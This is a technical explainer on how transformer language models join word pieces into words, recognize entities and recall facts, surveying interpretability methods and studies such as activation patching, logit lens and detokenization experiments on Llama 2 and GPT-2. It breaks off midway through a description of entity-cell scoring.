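# How transformers build entity and attribute representations layer by layer

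## How a transformer answers a factual question

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a good model ranks "Apple" as the most likely next word. The model acquired this ability during training, which adjusted its parameters using a large body of text. Researchers call the ability factual recall. They study it by measuring or altering the numbers inside trained models, a line of work known as mechanistic interpretability.

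Researchers usually split a fact into three parts. Beats Music is the entity (called the subject when a question is about it), ownership is the relation, and Apple is the attribute, which some papers call the object. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used the sentence about Beats Music as their example in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), which are both transformers, like most language models since.

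### From text to vectors and back

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). Common words get one token each, while rarer names are split into several. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". The model then looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, each row is a vector of 1,600 numbers. A token gets the same vector wherever it occurs, so "Music" starts out identical in "Beats Music" and "Sony Music", apart from a term that marks its position.

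After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position (here, the position of "by") by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

The model has to predict "Apple" from the vector at "by", which starts with no information about Beats Music. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a transformer that has no layers. Such a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". On the Beats Music prompt, it would predict whatever usually comes after "by".

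### What a layer does

Each layer contains two components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer), and each adds its output to the vector already there:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the MLP output. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. A single coordinate of the vector is therefore unlikely to represent one attribute,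 such as "owned by Apple".

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions available to it. It then takes a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, after passing each through matrices of its own:

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h}\sum_{c \le i} A_{ic}^{\ell,h}\, x_c^{\ell-1} W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$$

The attention weights $A$ determine which positions a head takes information from. The matrix $W_{VO}$ determines which part of that information the head moves and what form it arrives in, so a head can transform information as well as copy it.

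The condition $c \le i$ is the causal mask. It sets the weight on every later position to zero, because a model in training to predict the next token must not have that token as an input. In the example, the vector at "Beats" can never contain anything about "Music". The position of "Music", the last subject token, is the first that can draw on the whole name. And since "is owned by" comes afterwards, the vector at "Music" is the same, at every layer, whether the prompt goes on to ask about the owner, the founder or the headquarters. Anything the model adds there about Beats Music, it adds before the question has arrived. (Put the relation first, as in "The owner of Beats Music is", and this no longer holds.)

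The MLP formula contains only one position:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\!\left(W_I^{\ell}\,(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\right)$$

where $W_I$ and $W_F$ are matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. An MLP can rework what is already at "by", but it cannot reach back to "Music". Anything about the entity that turns up at "by" got there through attention. GPT-J differs slightly, in that its attention and MLP both read the stream as it stood before the layer, but the additive form is the same. It is also the form that Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write down for two much newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

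### The MLP as a key-value memory

MLPs hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, which makes them an obvious place to look for stored facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out constant terms, they write the MLP as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

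Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the incoming vector matches the key, and the function $f$ sets poor matches to zero or close to it. The neuron then adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to the match. Under this interpretation, a neuron could respond to the pattern "Beats Music" by writing a vector that favors "Apple".

Any two-layer network can be rewritten in terms of keys and values, so whether they mean anything has to be tested empirically. The team took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and retrieved the 25 text prefixes that activated each key most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these prefixes and found at least one for every key. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one key in layer 1 responded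 to texts ending in "substitutes". Patterns in higher layers were more often about meaning, and one key in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows.

The evidence on values is weaker. If a value is a prediction, its top token should match the word that followed the key's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is small but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons. This gives little reason to expect one neuron per fact. Theories of factual recall rely heavily on the lower layers, but the values there remain largely uninterpreted, possibly because those layers use different coordinates from the output.

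The key-value memory reading has remained useful in research. *Sparse autoencoders*, now a standard tool, are separate networks that researchers train to break a model's internal vectors into interpretable parts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that the neurons a model already has are nearly as interpretable as those parts.

### Reading a vector

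Suppose one wants to know whether the vector at "Music", halfway up the network, already contains "Apple". There are several ways to look.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* in 2020, is the least computationally demanding way to read an intermediate vector. It skips the remaining layers, multiplies the vector by the output matrix, and lists the top tokens. This can work because layers only add to the residual stream, so vectors in the middle of the network tend to keep the same coordinates as those at the end. But a token's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the network hasn't represented it. In one of the blogger's tests, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in a text, yet the lens showed "plasma" at that position only in the very last layers. The network had kept the word somewhere the lens did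 not read. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to give plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens addresses this by first passing the vector through a linear map plus a constant, trained separately for each layer.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's vectors. One would collect the vectors for many company names, label each with the company's owner, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with this method, including the risk that the probe memorizes the labels. Hewitt and Liang's control is to shuffle the labels at random and train the probe again. If it still does well, its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Linear probes mostly pass this test, but nonlinear ones often fail. A more serious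 problem is that a probe runs outside the model, so it may be able to read the owner from a vector even if the model does not. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes detected a property that was of no use in the model's training task.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model itself as the decoder. The vector at "Music" replaces the "x" in a different prompt, such as "The company that owns x is", and the model continues the text. The method needs no training, and the answer can be any text. Across twelve tasks, it clearly beat a linear probe on six and clearly lost on one. For naming a company's chief executive, it scored 47.8% against the probe's 5.0%. The scoring was generous, though, because an answer counted if inserting the vector at any layer produced the right word within 20 tokens.

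The paper also notes a subtler problem. The layers that run after the insertion can add information. If the vector encodes only that the entity is Beats Music, later layers may retrieve the owner. A Patchscope that returns "Apple" therefore shows that the model can derive "Apple" from the vector, but not that the vector already encoded it.

### Changing a vector and watching the answer

Researchers have to intervene in a model's computation to learn what information it uses. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy an internal vector from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the practical rules.

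The correct completion of "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple", and that of "Whole Foods is owned by" is "Amazon". Copying a vector from the Beats Music run into the Whole Foods run, called denoising, tests whether the vector is *sufficient* to restore "Apple". Copying a vector from the Whole Foods run into the Beats Music run, called noising, tests whether the vector it replaces was *necessary* for "Apple". Both experiments can only find components that treat the two prompts differently. Since both prompts are in English and ask for an owner, the experiments miss components that handle English or ownership in general. Finding the ones that handle ownership requires prompts that differ in the relation.

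Necessary and sufficient come apart easily. Suppose the answer depends on two components, A and B, and the experimenter patches only A:

| | Answer needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising A | no effect | restores the answer |
| Noising A | breaks the answer | no effect |

The problems in the right-hand column do occur in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does a job. In one case they made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head looked much less important than it was. Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. Patching the final vector at "by" always restores "Apple", but that vector already carries the result of all the earlier layers' work, so the test doesn't show that the last layer stores who owns Beats Music.

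*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the subject with random noise instead of using a second prompt.

Knockout needs no second prompt. Geva and colleagues (2023) blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier ones by extending the mask, and separately set the output of attention or MLP components to zero. A drop in the probability of "Apple" then shows that the blocked path or zeroed component mattered. Information may already have moved at an earlier layer or through another token, so they blocked attention in windows of nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. With zeroing, later layers may behave abnormally simply because a zero vector does not occur in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers,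 includes the same warning and uses zeroing when no contrasting prompt exists.

A single intervention therefore establishes little. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining four kinds of evidence: patching restores the behavior, ablation (disabling the part) destroys it, a simpler replacement for the mechanism preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples the researchers had not looked at. Few claims about factual recall have met all four criteria.

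### Two collections of facts

Most of the experiments use one of two datasets. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test methods for editing facts, adapting its 21,919 records from ParaRel, an earlier collection, and Wikidata, a public database. Each record holds a subject, a relation, the true attribute and a false one to replace it, such as Paris instead of Seattle as the site of the Space Needle. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), the records also include paraphrases, "neighborhood" prompts for checking whether an edit has also changed other facts, and prompts for longer text.

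Studies of recall mostly use only true statements that the model completes correctly, because there is no recall to study where the model fails. The 2023 study of GPT-2 and GPT-J kept about 1,200 statements per model. Hochman and colleagues kept 2,000 per model, all with one-token answers. Much of the evidence therefore concerns short, template-like sentences about facts the model already gets right.

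PopQA includes many more obscure entities. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) introduced it as a set of about 14,000 questions over 16 relations, also from Wikidata, and measured each entity's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. A typical question, quoted in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), is about George Rankin's occupation (politician). GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly. On the 4,000 least popular, a late version of GPT-3 scored 19%, only slightly above the 15% and 16% of GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. These models date from 2022 or earlier, but the dataset's range from famous to obscure entities makes it useful for studying how a model handles names that rarely appeared in its training data. A correct answer doesn't necessarily mean the model recalled the fact, because for some relations, such as nationality, it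 can often guess from the name.

### The standard account

Between 2021 and 2023, these tools produced an account that most later work starts from, though it is best treated as a hypothesis. In the first layers, attention gathers the pieces of the name at the last subject token, so that the vector at "Music" represents Beats Music. Early and middle MLPs then add attributes of the entity to that vector, such as its owner, its line of business and people connected with it. Meanwhile, attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last position. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the vector at "Music", which makes "Apple" the top prediction. Hochman and colleagues test part of this account on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and conclude that the popular version, in which each fact is stored in particular MLP layers, is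 "simplistic and misleading".

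## Joining word pieces into words

Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, has no token for the word "northeastern". Its tokenizer cuts the word into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. "Hawaii" takes two tokens with a capital letter and four without one. The model still handles such words, so somewhere in its layers it must combine the pieces into a single vector that represents the whole word. Researchers call this detokenization.

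Detokenization is more specific than the use of context. Context also changes the vector at "bank" between "river bank" and "savings bank", but both meanings already belong to the word "bank". If a tokenizer splits "poor" into po|or, the second piece is unrelated to the word "or", so the model has to replace its starting meaning entirely. Detokenization also does not include entity recognition, in which a model identifies the known entity a name refers to. Some researchers attribute recognition to individual neurons, which they call entity cells. A model could join "Men" and "nea" into a surname without identifying the sprinter. With names, the two steps are hard to tell apart in practice, and several studies treat "Neil Young" or "Star Wars" as the same sort of unit as "northeastern".

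### From single neurons to a stage of processing

The term comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, who trained models with a modified MLP that made neurons easier to interpret. In the early layers they found neurons that responded to the last piece of a split word, such as "ing" in Trend|ing or "arian" in Libert|arian. Some neurons in the last layers instead helped produce words piece by piece. One responded to "st" by raising the probability of "rag", as part of writing "stragglers". The team called this account very preliminary. They had judged neurons by the texts that activated them most strongly, and later lost confidence in that method.

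Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) for neurons that respond to a compound such as "social security" but not to either word in other contexts. For 21 compounds, they found many neurons that looked almost perfectly selective. On a wider sample of text, the same neurons also responded to a variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron for "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven". But when they added together the activations of three "social security" neurons, the total separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else. This works because only one phrase can end at a given position, so a model can represent each phrase with its own combination of shared neurons with little risk of confusion. Even in the early layers, then, looking for a single neuron that stands for a word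 is probably a mistake.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) made detokenization the first of four proposed stages of processing. The model then builds up features of the text, converts them into candidate predictions, and sharpens the result. Their evidence came from deleting whole layers or swapping neighboring ones. Models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy when a middle layer was missing or out of order, but interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. Attention heads in early layers also focused more on the previous five tokens than heads in later layers did. This evidence that early layers join tokens into words is circumstantial. In Pythia, the first MLP receives only the current token, so it cannot join anything, and Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding. They also warn that the stages overlap.

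### What the last piece of a word contains

If a model replaces word pieces with a representation of the whole word, information about the pieces might fade. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the token at a position, and its neighbors, from that position's vector. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers for both "Star" and "Wars". Accuracy also fell at the last token of ordinary split words, but not at "Star", where the name is still incomplete.

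Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, but a probe's failure to recover "Star" doesn't prove that the information is gone, because it may have changed form. The effect is also not a reliable way to detect words. When they used it to extract a list of units from 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b were split words or names. For Llama-3-8b, which has a token vocabulary four times larger, the share was 5%. Some of the other sequences were plausible units, such as "gold medalists", but both lists omitted nearly all the split words in the articles.

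In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of whole words, first by comparing real words with nonwords made by shuffling word pieces. A simple classifier told the two apart with 89% accuracy using the vector at the last piece, at layer 13 of Llama2-7B. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last piece, which suggests that the difference depends on the word being complete. The classifier's errors included labelling "Unitarianism" a nonword.

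Next they split words that normally have their own token, such as ca|ts, and checked whether the vector at "ts" came to resemble the embedding of "cats". (This is the logit lens with the input embeddings in place of the output matrix.) The match rate peaked above 80% around layer 15. Words without their own token have no embedding to compare with, so for those the team used Patchscopes, prompting the model to repeat a word. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 produced the full word 64% of the time. Most words became readable after 3 to 5 layers and some only after 15, but 23% of the multi-token words never became readable.

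### Where the joining happens

Kaplan and colleagues also proposed a mechanism for joining the pieces. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a word attends to the preceding piece much more than a whole word attends to the word before it. From layer 3, the pattern reverses. The word then appears in the MLP outputs a few layers before it dominates the residual stream. When the team zeroed only the MLP outputs that matched the word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, the share of readable words fell from 85% to 18%.

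Removing whatever looks like the word will naturally make the word harder to read, so their behavioral test matters more. When they split country names in two and asked for the capitals, the model answered correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when they zeroed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they zeroed those that matched the country's name. They concluded that attention gathers the pieces and MLPs retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon".

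The gathering step leaves a mark on a model's parameters, which Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found without running the model at all. They took the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, and broke the score that sets first-layer attention into six terms. One depends mainly on which two tokens are involved:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W_{QK}\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}$$

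Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, $W_{QK}$ is the matrix a head uses to match them, and the $\sigma$ terms rescale the result. The team computed this score for every token in the vocabulary, with "iens" as the current token. In one head the top two were "sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head gave high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Two further terms, which depend on position, give nearby tokens higher scores, so the head attends most to a token that is both nearby and a likely partner.

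This explains how a model could find the right pieces, but not what it does with them. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a word with its own token has close neighbors too, so something must keep the model from merging the word with those neighbors.

### Inside the second layer of Llama 2

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, provide the most detailed account so far. They collected 8,933 English words that Llama2-7B represents as single tokens and split each one artificially. The model's own vector for the intact word then serves as the reference. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two vectors at layer 30 of 32:

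$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(x^{30}_{\text{last piece}},\; x^{30}_{\text{whole word}}\right)$$

A value near 1 means that the model has rebuilt the word. The measure tracks behavior fairly well. In the fifth of splits with the highest values, the model's most likely next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, against 24% in the lowest fifth. A split can fail even when it follows the word's grammar. After advance|d, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". After ad|vanced, it predicts "technology", as it should.

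To separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter built more than 6,000 pairs of words that share their second piece and more than 6,000 that share their first. In one pair with the same second piece, po|or works (canonicity 0.91) and err|or fails (0.48). The position of "or" starts with the same embedding in both words, so the difference must come from what attention brings in from "po" or "err". In a pair with the same first piece, fo|lder works (0.94) and fo|od fails (0.51). Here attention has the same first piece to draw on, and the difference lies in how the model processes the second.

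The team then patched one component at a time at "or", from the po|or run into the err|or run, and measured how far the final vector moved toward the one for "poor":

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

where each $c$ is the similarity to the intact word from the successful split. Patching the attention output of Layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. (The paper counts layers from zero, so Layer 1 is the second layer.) The average similarity rose from 0.44 to 0.69, against 0.91 for a successful split. Activations from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

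In pairs like fo|lder and fo|od, the same attention patch closed 1% of the gap, as expected if attention carries information about the first piece. Patching the MLP output of Layer 1 closed 53%. The two figures happen to match, but they come from different sets of pairs, so they can't be added together to fully explain either set.

As a further control, Busigin and Pinter tested whether any two neighboring words would behave this way. They ran the attention patch on sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", which have no word pieces to join. On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words. Layer 1 attention carries context in ordinary text too, but its effect is about eight times as large when the model has to join pieces into a word.

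Three of the layer's heads account for 39 of the 53 percentage points, and the vectors they write point only weakly toward the embedding of the finished word (average cosine similarity 0.053). Attention therefore supplies information about "po" rather than the complete word "poor", and the MLP combines that information with "or".

### Lookup or gradual composition

Busigin and Pinter tested whether the MLP looks up a stored word by multiplying its output in Layer 1 by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 with the output at zero to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined, with no jump or plateau. They take this to rule out a discrete key-value lookup, a view they attribute to Kaplan and colleagues, among others.

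The conflict is narrower than it sounds, because Kaplan and colleagues write of MLPs retrieving words but call their lexicon "soft". They describe several vectors combining to form a word, possibly in more than one layer, and explicitly contrast this with a key-value dictionary.

The conclusion drawn from the scaling test is too broad. Even if the MLP fetched a stored vector for "poor", halving its output would add half of that vector, and the similarity would still change gradually. The key-value formula of Geva and colleagues is graded in the same way. The smooth curve is good evidence against the idea that later layers treat the word as present only once the signal passes some threshold. Testing whether the MLP's *response* is gradual would require varying its input, for example by blending the signal from "err" into the signal from "po".

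The two studies also report different depths because they measure different things. One finds words readable from layers 3 to 15, while the other places the main step in Layer 1. Patching the whole vector at the last piece after Layer 2 closes 80% of the gap for two-piece words, so by then the vector contains enough for later layers to finish building the word. A lens or a Patchscope needs a more complete representation of the word.

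### Longer words and single letters

Words with more pieces take more layers to join, but not proportionally more. Busigin and Pinter compared words that differ only in the first piece, such as ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion. Llama2-7B reached the 80% mark by Layer 2 for two-piece words, Layer 5 for three-piece words and Layer 6 for six-piece words.

The middle pieces help pass the information along. The team corrupted a successful run by replacing the vectors at the middle positions with those from the failed run. The tokens there were identical in both runs, so any harm had to come from information these positions had received from the first piece. Canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each position mattered for two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. Corrupting all the middle positions together did up to 1.6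 times as much harm as the sum of their separate effects, so the others partly compensate when only one is corrupted.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) describes a similar progression, in which models rebuild intermediate pieces before the full word. Its method uses this progression to choose new vocabulary entries for languages in non-Latin scripts, whose words tokenizers tend to split into many fragments.

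Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave models text split into single characters. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.3 and Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8. All three rebuilt many of the original tokens internally, but the number they rebuilt doesn't explain the differences in accuracy loss, since Llama recovered 70% of them at its best layer and Qwen 54%.

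Timing seems to matter more. Llama-3.2-3B recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Removing the early ones from the residual stream badly hurt its answers, while removing the late ones made little difference. Llama-3.2-3B was also the smallest of the three models, though, and size may account for part of its trouble. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the characters of each word in the first five layers, the models recovered fewer words, which fits the role of attention in the Llama 2 experiments.

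### Why some models take longer

Busigin and Pinter repeated their analysis on twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention carried information about the first piece and an MLP combined it with the last, but the number of layers this took varied widely. The variation correlated with how each model represents token order.

GPT-2 and some other older models use *learned absolute* positions, adding a trained vector for each position to the embedding there. *Rotary* encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that their match depends on the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi, a third method, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Models with rotary encoding generally needed 1 to 5 layers to close 80% of the gap, and those with learned absolute positions needed 5 to 10. Longer words needed more layers. The table gives the first layer at which eight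 of the models reached 80%.

| Model | Positions | Layers in model | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 14 |

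The models don't divide the same way by size, depth, tokenizer or training text. GPT-J and GPT-Neo, for instance, fall into different groups but share a tokenizer and a training corpus. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the preceding token in one step, whereas a model with absolute positions must first determine which token that is. They have not tested this explanation. The group with learned absolute positions also contains only five models from three families, all from 2022 or earlier. Training one model twice and changing only the encoding would give stronger evidence than comparing more models.

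Kamoda and colleagues' weight analysis found suitable attention patterns in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. In GPT-2 XL, however, patching the vector after Layer 1 closes just 2.3% of the gap, so attending to the right piece is evidently only the first step. The difference also matters for research on facts, because much of the standard account is based on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. GPT-2 XL could still be joining the pieces of a four-piece name a third of the way through its layers, where MLPs are supposed to be adding attributes already.

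### Detecting a failed join

If the early layers decide whether a word comes together, their vectors should reveal the outcome. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the early-layer vectors in each group, and used the difference as a direction:

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

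The further a new vector lies along $\hat d$, the more likely the join is to succeed. At Layer 2 of Llama2-7B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. With shuffled labels, the probe's AUROC fell to chance. A direction fitted on isolated words still scored 0.91 on different words in sentences, so the probe had not just memorized its examples. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

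A system could use such a probe to flag a misread word before the model writes anything. The scores somewhat overstate how well the probe works, because the team left out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart.

### Names without a token of their own

Canonicity requires an intact version of the word for comparison, and only words with their own token have one. Busigin and Pinter therefore had to exclude rare words, technical terms and most proper names, and they say it is an open question whether their mechanism applies to them. This is the main gap for factual recall, because entity names tend to be words of these kinds.

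Models may join the pieces of a name differently from those of an artificially split word. A tokenizer normally keeps "error" whole, so the split err|or rarely if ever appears in training. Pietro Mennea is split into the same four pieces almost every time, so a model can learn to join them, although the name may not appear often. Beats Music is a different case because both parts are words in their own right. It falls somewhere between po|or, which is one word split in two, and "the cat", which is two separate words, and the experiments don't show which it resembles more.

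A multi-token concept has no single reference vector, and a substitute is hard to find. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that averaging the vectors of the parts would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same representation. Patchscopes doesn't need a reference vector. The newer Template Lens and Oracle Lens provide a vector for the whole concept, but only after extensive preparation.

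In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), the model Phi-2 reproduced an entity's exact name from the vector of its last token in 64% of cases. This rose to 93% when the model also had the original text, but it could then find the token there and copy the ones before it. The study concludes that the last token does not, in general, store the whole name. Exact reproduction is a strict test, though, because a vector might identify Mandelbrot, which takes four tokens, without containing everything the model needs to spell the name.

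## Recognizing an entity

After joining "Men" and "nea", a model still has to identify Pietro Mennea as a particular sprinter. By then, the vector at the last subject token may contain enough information to spell the name, indicate which entity it refers to, and give attributes such as the person's sport. Experiments usually test for only one of these, and it is easy to mistake the result for evidence of another. For example, a model could spell an invented name that refers to nobody, or identify a person without having the requested fact.

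### Names, identities and attributes

*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* trained one extra input vector per layer to prompt the model to write out a name, given only the internal vector from the name's last token. Phi-2 can write out most names this way, as the previous section reported, but it reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, and only 19% when it also had the original text to copy from. Phi-2 therefore treats names as units in a way that it does not treat arbitrary strings. A name's frequency in a large training corpus predicted success better than its number of tokens did.

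Phi-2's errors show that reproducing a name's spelling is different from identifying the entity. Given the vector for "Rangoon", it wrote "Yangon", which counted as a failure although both names refer to the same city. It turned "M. Waugh" into "J. Waugh", which has the same surname but names a different person. It replaced the Norwegian biathlete Ole Einar Bjørndalen with Bjørn Dæhlie, a Norwegian cross-country skier, so the vector seems to have conveyed roughly the right kind of person but not which one.

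Spelling and attributes come apart too. When the team averaged the vectors over all the tokens of a name, Phi-2 reproduced more names. But a linear map from landmarks to their countries then worked less well than it did on the last token's vector alone. A vector can thus be a better source for the name and a worse one for the facts. (Names are in fact seldom readable along the layers that recall needs, as the next section explains.)

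An alias such as "City of Lights" tests identity more directly, because nothing in its spelling points to Paris. At the position of "Lights", the same method produced "City of Lights" from layer 6 of Phi-2, "Paris, the City of Light" from layer 11, and "Paris" from layer 26. The model may be resolving the alias over successive layers, but this is one example, and layer 21 gave "City of Lights" again. The method also feeds each vector back in at the bottom of the network, so, as with Patchscopes, the layers that then process it may turn "City of Lights" into "Paris".

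### The same entity under different names

If a model fully resolved every name to an entity, it would give the same answers whichever name appeared in the question. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models. It used Wikipedia's redirect pages to find other names for the subjects of 14,672 facts, which gave 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the name.

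The answers often changed when a name was written differently. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It gave J. M. Coetzee's birthplace as Cape Town with or without the periods in his initials. Misspelling the name of the baseball player Stan Coveleski as "Stan Covaleski" changed another correct answer to "actor". Across the 13 models, changes in punctuation, capitals or accents did the least harm, aliases and abbreviations did the most, and common errors generally fell in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult.

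Sometimes the less standard name worked better. Pythia-12B got the sport of José García Castro wrong but answered correctly for "Pepillo II", the same man. Still, facts learned under one name seem to be partly available under another. Including the entity's total frequency under all its names often improved the prediction of accuracy, whereas only the frequency of the name in the question should matter if models memorized facts separately for each name.

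The reverse problem is distinguishing entities whose names overlap, such as San Diego and San Francisco. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), vectors from early layers could be used to choose the right entity in about 74% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest at layer 4 and tended to be higher for entities whose vectors formed clearly separate clusters.

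### Entity cells

If early layers already distinguish entities, individual neurons might be what distinguishes them. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for such neurons in seven models. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

They selected 200 popular entities, mostly from PopQA, and put them into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation $a_{\ell j}$ of every neuron $j$ in every layer $\ell$. They then compared it with the neuron's average activation $\bar a_{\ell j}$ on 399 generic prompts, in units of its standard deviation $\sigma_{\ell j}$ there:

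$$z_{\ell j}(x) = \frac{a_{\ell j}(x) - \bar a_{\ell j}}{\epsilon + \sigma_{\ell j}}$$

The stability score combines these values over all the prompts $x_i$ about one entity:

$$S_{\ell j} = \frac{\left(\text{mean}_i\; z_{\ell j}(x_i)\right)^2}{\text{std}_i\; z_{\ell j}(x_i) + \epsilon}$$

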